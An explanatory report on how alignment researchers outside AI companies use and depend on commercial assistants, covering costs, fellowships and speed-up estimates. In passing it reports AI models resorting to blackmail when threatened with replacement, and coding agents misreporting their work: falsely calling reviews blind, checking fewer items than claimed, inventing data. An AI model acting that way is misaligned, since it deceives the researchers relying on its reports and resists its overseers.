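# How alignment researchers outside the AI companies depend on commercial AI assistants

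## Alignment researchers outside the AI companies and the tools they use

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Some of it is done at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. University groups, fellowship programmes, small nonprofits and independent researchers living on grants also do alignment research. These outside researchers do much of their work with AI models that they rent from the companies whose systems they study. A lab can raise the price of a model, restrict what customers may do with it, or shut it down, and a government could also order restrictions. Any of these changes could affect outside alignment research.

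Some alignment research is mathematical and needs little equipment, but empirical projects need more. Researchers choose a behaviour that worries them, build a situation in which it might appear, run one or more models through it many times, and count how often it does. The project produces code, a dataset, usually a paper, and sometimes a specially trained model. In one project from an Anthropic-funded fellowship, for instance, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information on their own. When threatened with replacement or faced with a goal conflict, models from several labs engaged in harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

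### Four kinds of outside researcher

There are probably several hundred alignment researchers outside the AI companies, perhaps a thousand, but nobody has an exact count. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an estimate posted on the forum LessWrong, put technical AI safety (a field somewhat wider than alignment) at about 600 full-time staff in 67 active organisations, an average of nine each. That total includes teams inside the companies, so the number outside is smaller. The estimate relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, plus what its author called an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that each new version had revised past figures upwards, and suggested that the true figure could be 50 to 100 percent higher. Counting by organisation also tends to miss independent researchers.

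A university group consists of a professor, some doctoral students, and one or two postdoctoral researchers. Its projects can last years because doctorates take that long, and most of its money comes from research grants.

Fellowship programmes work to much shorter timescales. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers in Berkeley and London, describes itself as the largest. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, described a programme that took 100 fellows twice a year and planned to grow. By summer 2026, a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS added an autumn cohort that year, making three a year. That is a lot of people for a field this size, but 120 fellows working for twelve weeks supply only about 28 person-years of labour.

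A MATS fellow has to produce something quickly. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, usually write a research plan midway and present results at a closing symposium. In the group of projects that Anthropic staff supervise, fellows spend the first week or so trying out ideas before they have a fixed project. An autumn fellow who went two weeks without a working coding tool would lose a fifth of the programme. Fellows are not guaranteed human help with code. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, and one of its biosecurity mentors warns applicants, "I will not debug code."

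For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. It also provides a monthly compute budget for rented processors and model use, of up to $8,000 for non-technical work and up to $16,000 for technical work. The autumn 2026 cohort got a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a compute budget of $8,000, so the ceiling for technical projects has doubled and is now two and a half times the stipend. Fellows can also apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80 percent of those who apply get one, which brings the length of their projects closer to a year.

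Most of this money is philanthropic. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $15.5 million in cash during 2025 from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. The page also lists AI companies as donors of tools. OpenAI gave subscriptions and coding-agent access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026, Google gave an award worth $100,000 in 2025, and Anthropic gave $35,000 of credits in 2024. These gifts are small compared with what the programme could spend on compute. If 120 fellows each used the $24,000 of compute that MATS advertises for a fellowship, one cohort's compute would cost about $2.9 million.

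Nonprofits employ salaried researchers on agendas that outlast any one grant, and their needs differ. The Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley, works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. In its MATS listing, it looks for fellows with a strong background in mathematics. By contrast, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for deception needs thousands of model runs.

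Independent researchers have the least institutional support. They live on a personal grant or savings, and no institution negotiates with suppliers for them. The new MATS Residency offers a similar way of working, but with an office. It will take up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months and give them a high degree of independence. One of the topics MATS most wants residents to work on is the safe automation of alignment research, which includes ensuring that people can check AI-assisted work.

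The four kinds overlap. University staff mentor fellows, fellows found nonprofits, and the residency has room for alumni who are temporarily unable to join a lab. The Anthropic Fellows Program blurs the most important distinction, between researchers inside and outside the companies. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, for four months each, with about $15,000 a month for compute. Anthropic staff propose projects, which the fellows choose from and shape. Over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent later joined the company. The fellows are outside researchers in one sense, because they come from outside and their results are mostly public, but a frontier lab provides their questions, mentors and money. If that lab restricted its tools, it would presumably make an exception for its own fellows, so their position is a poor guide to that of other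 outside researchers.

### What they rent, and at what price

The simplest tool is the chat assistant, a model that answers questions in a browser or an app. A coding agent is a program, often running on the researcher's own machine, that sends the task and the relevant files to a model on the supplier's computers. The model replies with an action, such as an edit to a file or a command to run. The program carries it out and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the code works or the researcher steps in. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

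Individuals usually pay for both through a monthly subscription. Anthropic includes Claude Code in every paid plan but not in the free one. Its plans also limit use of the Fable models, its most capable on general sale. Subscribers to Max and Ultra, the middle and top individual plans, can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on these models, while subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, must buy extra credits to use them. In November 2026 Pro cost $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200, according to AI Toolbox, a company that sells add-ons for Claude. Ultra's price is 1.25 percent of the compute ceiling of a technical fellow at MATS. For anyone with such a budget, the risk of losing access to an assistant matters much more than its price. The $200 may matter more to an independent researcher without funding.

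The third tool is the API, a paid interface through which a researcher's own program sends requests to the supplier's model. Researchers use it for experiments that ask a model the same question ten thousand times. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and charge more for output than for input. In late 2026 the two leading suppliers both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their top general models, GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page). OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost a quarter as much.

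An experiment with 1,000 scenarios, each run ten times, would use 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens if the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 per run. At these rates, it would cost $560 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Running it on a dozen models at similar prices, with a few false starts, could use up a month's budget.

Coding agents run up costs differently. Each turn sends the whole conversation again, as the software engineer Cahid Arda Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, explains, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. Suppose that every step adds *c* tokens to the conversation. Over *n* steps the model reads

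*c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-step session produces a conversation of 200,000 tokens. But the model processes the whole conversation again at each step, so the input adds up to 10.1 million tokens, or about $81 at the full input rate. Suppliers reduce this cost through caching, which means they store the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charge far less to read it again. At OpenAI's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra ($10 per million tokens to store new text for half an hour, $0.40 to reread it), the input for the same session costs about $6 if the researcher sets it up properly.

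Chat assistants, coding agents and APIs run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can withdraw any of them, usually with notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It announced the December 11, 2026 shutdown of its reasoning model o3 exactly six months ahead, but its timetable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shows three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Withdrawal can also be sudden. In a past announcement on its Fable page, Anthropic apologized to customers for the loss of access to Claude Fable 5, and it later restored access.

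Fine-tuning is the service whose decline matters most to alignment researchers. The customer sends in examples, and the supplier trains its model further on them and hosts the altered copy. Researchers use this to deliberately give a model a known flaw and test whether their methods detect it. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, but it closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, so a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the last permitted day would work for about a week. Enterprise customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms, according to the software company Tessl (2026), though this is less useful to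 doctoral students than to large companies.

The last tool is the open-weight model, a file of trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own processors or rented ones. Users pay for machine time rather than by the token. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, often with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The developer can decline to release a successor, but it cannot delete a copy already on a university's computers. A cloud provider could still refuse to rent out the processors, and the model may not do the work as well as a commercial one.

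### The model as a tool and the model as the thing studied

Alignment researchers can use the same commercial model as a research tool and as an object of study. A model is a *research tool* when it helps carry out the work, for example by writing code, searching the literature or sorting results. It is the *object of study* when the finding is about that model. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine swapping in a different model of equal ability. If the paper's conclusion would still be about the same thing, the model was a tool.

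In a study of subliminal learning, another project that Anthropic lists among its fellows' work, AI models can serve as both objects of study and research tools. The study examines a "teacher" model with a preference for owls, which generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model, which picks up the preference when trained on those numbers, although nothing in them refers to owls. Misaligned behaviour passes between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but the effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model. A team repeating the work would need models that it can train further, through a fine-tuning service or with open weights. Any competent coding agent could write the filtering scripts and draw the graphs.

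Withdrawing a model does more harm to researchers who are studying it than to those who use it as an assistant. A researcher who uses o3 as an assistant can switch to GPT-6.1 Sol, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and lose perhaps an afternoon. A researcher halfway through measuring how o3 behaves has no replacement, since new results would describe a different model. Safeguards also affect the two groups differently. When a query to Fable 5.2 triggers the filters for cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic has a less capable model answer instead. A researcher who wanted help gets a somewhat worse answer, while one who was measuring Fable 5.2 has to exclude the answer from the data because it came from another model.

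A model is sometimes both a research tool and the subject of the research. Another group of Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts. The agents did the searching, and the research finding was how well they did it. A model that grades other models' transcripts is a tool by the swapping test, but a careful team will also study its errors.

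How much an outside group depends on its suppliers, meaning how much output it would lose by switching to the best substitute, is determined by its use of AI models as tools. Treating the models it studies separately also avoids double counting. If Anthropic closed the API, a team that tests Claude for deception would lose its subject, however good its other assistants were, but that loss wouldn't show how much of the team's code Claude had been writing. In practice the two roles often go together, because a group can use a single account with one supplier to pay for both the agent that writes the experiment and the model that the experiment is about.

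## What they use assistants for, and when use becomes dependence

An outside researcher may use a commercial assistant every day and lose very little if it disappears, or need it for only one step and be unable to finish a project without it. The loss depends on which parts of the work the researcher has handed over, so it helps to follow one project from start to finish.

### A fellowship project from question to paper

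Suppose two fellows have twelve weeks to find out whether a model trained to flatter people about their writing also flatters them about their health. They need to produce training examples, train an open-weight model on them, question both that model and a copy without the training, and count the flattering answers. This project is imaginary, but most of the working details below come from Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), an account of a MATS fellowship that ran from January to March that year.

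The fellows start by reading and settling on a question. Kane estimates that this takes most MATS teams two weeks at most, though Kane's own team spent about five. An agent can search for papers and summarise them. To try out an idea quickly, Kane put the same question to models from several companies through OpenRouter, which needs no code. The fellows still decide which question is worth twelve weeks, and some of what they need to know isn't online. Kane avoided pursuing two ideas only because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone else was already working on them. Without an agent, the reading would take longer, but the project would go ahead.

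Next they design the experiment, which mostly means choosing what to compare. Models can suggest good follow-up experiments once they have a first result, according to *You and Your Research Agent*, a set of lessons from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They do worse when the relevant knowledge is in old Slack threads and researchers' memories of what has already failed. Kane had particular trouble with experimental controls. When Kane asked Claude to arrange blind reviews, a second copy of the model was supposed to compare two datasets and guess which behaviour one of them contained. Claude frequently put the behaviour's name in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. Without the agent at this stage, the fellows would lose some suggestions and an easy second opinion.

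Agents may soon do more of the design, at least where success is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against ten known problems, such as deception. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. However, the human researchers had at most eight hours, and every attempt was scored on public benchmarks. The flattery project has no ready-made score that would reveal a badly chosen control.

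The fellows would notice the loss of an agent at once when coding. Kane, who had never used a GPU (the kind of processor researchers train models on) before the fellowship, used Claude Code for all programming, including small conveniences such as a script that displayed training conversations in colour. The fellows describe what they want, read at least the parts of the code that could spoil the result, and block commands that could delete their work. They may also have to explain specialised software to the agent. *Automating AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the safety packages its authors tried to load into the coding tool Cursor either lacked suitable documentation or had documentation in a format that Cursor could not index well.

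Users disagree about the best way to set up an agent. Goodfire's main lesson was to give the agent a notebook, a document in which code runs piece by piece and earlier results stay in memory. Kane found Claude very bad at notebooks and had it write ordinary scripts instead. Their tools may explain the difference, since Goodfire had built its own software to let agents run notebook code directly.

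If the agent disappeared in week eight, the fellows would have to write the remaining code themselves, after first understanding thousands of lines that neither of them wrote. Goodfire calls this backlog "deep" validation debt and warns that it locks teams into using agents. It considers unreviewed experimental results less harmful because a researcher can ignore them and still work on related questions.

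The experiments run on rented processors. At first Kane left them running overnight, but later realised that 32 GPUs could do in half an hour what two GPUs did in eight hours, for about the same price, since both use 16 GPU-hours. An agent can start the jobs and check on them, so the fellows' attention becomes the bottleneck. Kane could supervise two substantial experiments at once, plus one or two small pieces of analysis. When Kane ran four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws. Losing the agent would matter less here than in coding, because jobs already under way would continue and Kane distributed runs across machines with an ordinary tracking service, Weights & Biases.

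The fellows now have perhaps 10,000 answers to classify. A script can send each one to a model, which labels it as flattering or not. A person reading one a minute would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, so without any model the fellows would have to use a much smaller sample.

They also have to check the agent's account of the results. Even with a script that called another model, Claude often checked fewer than a tenth of the items Kane had asked about. Goodfire's researchers saw agents invent data when a bug blocked the real results, describe a mediocre score as a meaningful signal, and accept an impossible 100 percent accuracy without question. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents whose reports of ablation studies (tests that remove part of a model to see what changes) did not match their code. A second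 model can catch some of these problems. In one case, Goodfire had GPT-5 review a log of Claude Sonnet 4's work, and it found an error in the experiment's code. Teams that check one company's model with another's need access to both.

By the end of the program, the fellows have a symposium talk to give and perhaps a paper to submit. Many fellows in Kane's cohort submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. An agent can draw the graphs and tidy the prose, while the fellows decide what the results support. Without the agent, they would have to work some late nights, and more if they were writing in a second language.

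### How widely outside groups use them

Kane is only one fellow, and much of the evidence about fellowships and short courses is similarly limited. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot, an organisation that trains newcomers to AI safety, advises people on 30-hour research sprints to use models or coding agents for all their code. This advice is consistent with Kane's example, but BlueDot does not count how many people follow it. OpenAI's gift of coding-agent access to MATS shows that fellows could get the tools, but not how much they used them.

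Surveys that cover universities sample wider populations than alignment researchers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, 37 percent of them academics and doctoral students. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code, and on average they had been using coding agents for seven months. METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and it paid most of those who took part. People interested in AI tools were presumably more likely to answer, so the share who regularly use Claude Code is probably below half among technical academics in general. It could easily be above half among empirical alignment researchers, who work with these models all day.

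Other university departments have been slower to adopt coding agents. Of the 1,260 social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026, 81 percent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has no obvious reason to understate the second figure. The comparison with METR's sample is rough because the two surveys had different questions and respondents, but it suggests that general figures for academic AI use are a poor guide to the use of coding agents.

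The best evidence from small organisations is again testimony. Goodfire reports that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. It wrote this when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were current, so the practice goes back to 2025. But Goodfire is an enthusiastic adopter that builds its own agents, and a nonprofit working on mathematical theory might use AI tools very differently.

Disclosures in papers are more specific about tasks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of bias in agents that grade other agents, reports AI help with coding and editing. Claude Code also proposed categories for one set of errors, and the authors edited and finalized those categories in advance. They did not use AI to formulate the research questions, design the experiments or interpret the results.

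*Silent Revision* (2026), a single-author study of undisclosed changes to the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, delegated more. Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the first classification of 710 commitments, repeated the classification three times and blindly reclassified the 249 disputed ones. Two other Claude models acted as second coders, whose job is to classify a sample independently so that readers can judge whether the categories are reliable. A professor might ask two doctoral students to do that, but a lone author may have nobody to ask, so the job might not have been done without the models. All three models came from the same frontier developer, the kind of company the study examines. The author wrote the classification rules and settled every disputed case, which limits the damage that a shared bias could do.

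Authors choose what to disclose, and two papers can't establish what is typical. Application rules are an even weaker guide, because they cover only admission. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test permits it, and that MATS monitors for this. But once Kane was in the program, MATS paid for a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription.

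### Use, reliance and dependence

Most of this evidence concerns *use*, which means any work done with an assistant, however trivial. Two other quantities matter more for what happens when access changes. *Reliance* is the share of a group's research output that it would lose if it had no AI assistant at all. *Dependence* is the share it would lose if it had to switch from commercial assistants to the best substitute, which for most groups would be an open-weight model. If a group produces *C* with commercial assistants, *S* with the substitute and *N* with none, then

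reliance = 1 − *N*/*C*

dependence = 1 − *S*/*C*.

In the comparison, the people, budget, period and standard of work stay the same, but the group can change its plans. In it, all commercial assistants also become unavailable at the same time. If Anthropic alone withdrew its assistants, most groups would move to OpenAI or Google and lose much less.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group completes 10 projects in a given period with commercial agents, but would complete 8.6 with the best substitute and 6 with no assistant. The group's reliance is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent, and its dependence is 1 − 8.6/10, or 14 percent. Assistants add four projects, and the substitute preserves 2.6 of them, or 65 percent of the benefit. A group can therefore rely heavily on AI while depending only modestly on the companies that sell it. If open-weight models improved until the group could finish 9.5 projects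 with them, dependence would fall to 5 percent and reliance would stay at 40 percent.

In a survey, METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made people's work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. If *m* is that multiple, reliance is 1 − 1/*m*, so these answers give a rough estimate of 29 to 50 percent. They are self-reports, and METR suspects that some are too high, a problem that matters for all estimates of speed-up. The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, rather than employees, capture most of the value of the work. These questions compare having AI with not having it, so they don't measure dependence on commercial assistants. Someone who would pay a great deal to avoid working without AI might pay very little to avoid using an open-weight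 model.

The long-run figures also leave out the time it takes to switch, which matters much more to a short fellowship than to a university group with years to finish. Suppose the group in the example produces nothing for two weeks while it sets up the substitute and gets used to it. Over a year it would have 50 productive weeks out of 52 at 86 percent of its old rate, so it would lose about 17 percent of its output. A team of fellows with the same needs would have 10 productive weeks out of 12 and would lose about 28 percent.

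### Three hard cases

A theorist who uses AI only for editing may open a chat assistant every morning and so appear in a survey as a daily user. If the editing help saves a week a year, reliance is about 2 percent, and dependence is lower still because open-weight models can edit too. These figures would change if the theorist began asking a model to find or check proofs. Mathematical ability is a constraint in this part of the field. One mentor on MATS's *Summer 2026* page warns that applicants with philosophical depth but almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. Someone who used a model to make up for weak mathematics could go from 2 percent reliance to a high figure within one project.

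A fellow who cannot program without an agent would complete no empirical work with no assistant, so their reliance is 100 percent. Their dependence may still be close to zero if an open-weight agent can write the same code. But a weaker agent gets stuck more often, and this fellow might lose the whole project to a bug that an experienced programmer would fix in an hour. A fairly small difference in the quality of the substitute could therefore move dependence among people who can't program from very low to very high.

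Data from one supplier gives some reason to think such fellows can do good work while they have a strong agent. Anthropic found that expertise in the subject, rather than skill at coding, made people more effective with Claude Code. Experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. But Anthropic was studying users of its own product, and an error in an alignment experiment can go unnoticed for longer than one that crashes an app.

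The third case is a team whose experiment requires one company's fine-tuning service. An example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, which MATS lists as related research. The team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then acted in misaligned ways on a broad range of prompts unrelated to coding. As in the study of subliminal learning, the team's main constraint is permission to train the model.

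Whether an open-weight model could replace the service depends on what the team wants to claim. To show that narrow training can make a language model broadly misaligned, the team could train an open-weight model and look for the effect. Finding it would be enough, but a negative result would be harder to interpret, since the effect might still occur in larger models or in models with different earlier training. If the claim is about GPT-4.1 in particular, the study will become impossible when OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes. That may be the more serious loss for the team, but it does not count towards dependence, since the model is the object of study.

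### How dependence grows

Dependence can rise even if the assistants stay the same, because people and plans adapt to them. The most familiar worry is that researchers lose skills they no longer practise. In the worked example, the group completes 6 projects without AI because its members can still program. If they got out of practice, that number might fall to 4, which would raise reliance from 40 to 60 percent. Dependence would rise too, though probably by less. The substitute is a weaker assistant and leaves more work for people, so the group might complete 8 projects with it instead of 8.6, which would raise dependence from 14 to 20 percent.

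The evidence for this is indirect. Goodfire warned about code that nobody understands, but that is a loss of knowledge about a particular project, not of the ability to program. Kane stopped reviewing plotting code every time, and avoided a faster, more expensive mode of Claude for fear of "withdrawal symptoms" on going back to normal speed. The remark about withdrawal is a partly serious joke from one person. None of these accounts include measurements of anyone's skills before and after using assistants.

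Some newcomers may never learn the skills at all. BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too little time to learn both engineering and research, and that beginners should work on research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments and learn from surprising results. The argument is convincing for a sprint this short. BlueDot's suggestion for catching faulty code, which is to have the same model summarise the code and to question it until the researcher is confident, is less convincing. Kane's experience of blind reviews that were not blind suggests that a model's own account of its work is a poor check, yet a beginner who never learns to read the code has little else to rely on.

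Hiring can have the same effect on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) is seeking senior people for its paid Residency and requires no background in machine learning. It argues that as models improve, research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. Anthropic is a frontier lab, so its residents will have frontier models to work with. An outside group that hired on the same principle would be relying on continued paid access to such models.

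Outside the labs, the evidence is mixed on how much coding skill matters. Although MATS admits newcomers to machine learning, one mentor for summer 2026, whose stream was on controlling untrusted AI, still wanted solid Python skills, and another placed a high value on fast execution. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis hosted outside MATS's website, recommends giving less weight to a standard coding test. Across three cohorts, test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis does not attribute this to AI. Part of the reason may be that most people who got in had done well on the test, so their scores differed too little to predict much. Still, if programmes drop such tests, later cohorts will probably include more people who can't program without an agent.

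Groups also start to choose projects that only make sense with agents. On a small scale, participants in BlueDot's sprint plan 30 hours of research on the assumption that coding takes minutes. Chen and colleagues' study is a much larger example, and it would have nothing to test without automated researchers. For *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) ran about 5,300 research agents on six Claude and GPT models to refine a letter that teaches agents to avoid duplicating one another's projects. Over about 50 versions, Fantl tracked whether agents that came across the letter in their search results opened it and followed its advice. Chen's and Fantl's studies are largely about the agents themselves, so losing access to them would mostly mean losing the subject of the research. The flattery project is more typical. Two people could do it by hand, but they would probably choose a smaller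 question if they knew in advance that they had to.

That makes dependence hard to observe from individual projects. Even if every project in a group's plan needs a commercial agent, the group's loss without one might be modest if it had a few months' notice, because it would drop some projects, shrink others and take up questions that need less code. A fellow in week eight would not have time to make those changes.

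## How much assistants speed up research

Estimates of how AI assistants affect technical work range from a slowdown of about a sixth, in a randomised trial in early 2025, to a fourfold increase in output, reported by Anthropic staff about their own work in March 2026. The estimates differ partly because models improved a great deal in between, and partly because the trial timed people on particular tasks while the staff gave an impression of everything they produced.

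### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were already fixed, nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into several. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in models, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

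The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent (a speed-up factor of 1.32), and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 percent (1.25). The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (0.84). METR also asked outside experts for predictions, which were even further off, with economists expecting a 39 percent cut in time and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

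The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Someone who has spent five years on a project can often write a fix faster than they can explain the project's requirements to a model.

The trial's measurement of AI tools is out of date. The models are several generations old, and more than half of the programmers had never used Cursor before. The finding about self-assessment may stay relevant longer, because even after many hours with the tools, the programmers were wrong about whether they helped at all. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, so heavy users today may judge better. The finding is still a good reason to discount any speed-up estimate based on people's impressions.

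### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the results unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

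Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

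A trial can understate the speed-up from AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI makes no difference to 70 of them but does the other 30 in a tenth of the time. With AI the whole list takes 146 hours instead of 200, a speed-up of about 1.4. If the developer submitted only the 70, the trial would show no speed-up. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Timing also became harder, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and couldn't say how many hours each task had taken.

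So self-reports are probably too high and recent trials too low. They also often measure different things. In its survey of technical workers, METR defined speed as the difference in how long tasks take, and value as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Speed can increase more than value when people use an assistant for work they would never have done by hand. Kwa lists examples from METR's own staff, including drawing a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and completely redoing a project's statistics for one sanity check. Other small nonprofits probably use assistants for some similar work. Kwa thinks it plausible that AI makes writing such code more than 20 times faster and that the code is only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. At 20 times the speed and 5 percent of the value, an hour spent on it produces no more value than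 an hour of ordinary coding by hand.

### Newer measurements of machine-learning work

There seems to be no randomised trial of alignment researchers. The nearest substitute is METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

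Everyone in the pilot had an assistant, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one but means the pilot can't measure how much researchers rely on AI as such. It is more useful for studying dependence on commercial assistants, because it compares a better assistant with a worse one on code that many outside researchers use. However, both models are commercial, and a script's running time is unusually easy to score.

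METR also examined research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The pace at which a company's models improve is also a distant proxy for how fast two fellows can finish a paper.

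Anthropic's staff give higher figures for their own work. The company's heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, which suggests a few people gave very large answers. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected these figures were inflated, in a thread that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. By March 2026 the median self-reported increase in output had risen to fourfold, according to Kwa.

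Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and uses an economic model to build scenarios of faster academic research. With current AI abilities, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Anthropic presents this as a scenario based on its assumptions, not a forecast.

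Testing the models on their own, without people, won't settle how much they speed up research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

A fellow who codes three times as fast won't finish a project three times as fast, because reading, thinking and arguing with a mentor take as long as before. If an assistant speeds up a share *p* of the work *s* times and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up for the whole project is

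1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The share *p* is a share of the time the work took before AI. For example, if a project takes ten weeks by hand and six of them go to coding, running experiments and sorting answers, then *p* = 0.6. With *s* = 3, those six weeks shrink to two. The other four weeks don't change, so the project takes six weeks and the overall speed-up is 10/6, or about 1.67.

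Even an agent that did its share instantly would leave four weeks of work, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.5 here. Today's agents may well write code 20 times as fast as a person, but *s* = 20 gives only 2.33. Speeding up the remaining work would help more. If the agent also did two of the other four weeks' work three times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.67 to 2.14. Making it five times as fast at the original six weeks' work, instead of three, would raise the figure only to 1.92.

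The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a group with a dependence of 14 percent. Its commercial agents have *s* = 3 and its substitute has *s* = 2, so the substitute takes 50 percent longer on the work it does. The group loses much less than that overall because much of each project never involved an assistant.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, however cheap code becomes. In practice, researchers with cheap code may run an extra control or test a hunch instead of debating it. Kwa uses a more general model from economics, which in the same notation is

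*U* = [*p* × *s*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

*U* is the overall speed-up, and σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. When σ is 0, coding can't replace other work at all, and the equation becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, *U* approaches *s* to the power *p*. The table compares the two cases for *p* = 0.6, again as an illustration.

| Speed-up on the assisted work (*s*) | Overall, fixed mix (σ = 0) | Overall, flexible mix (σ = 1) |
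|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.50 | No limit |

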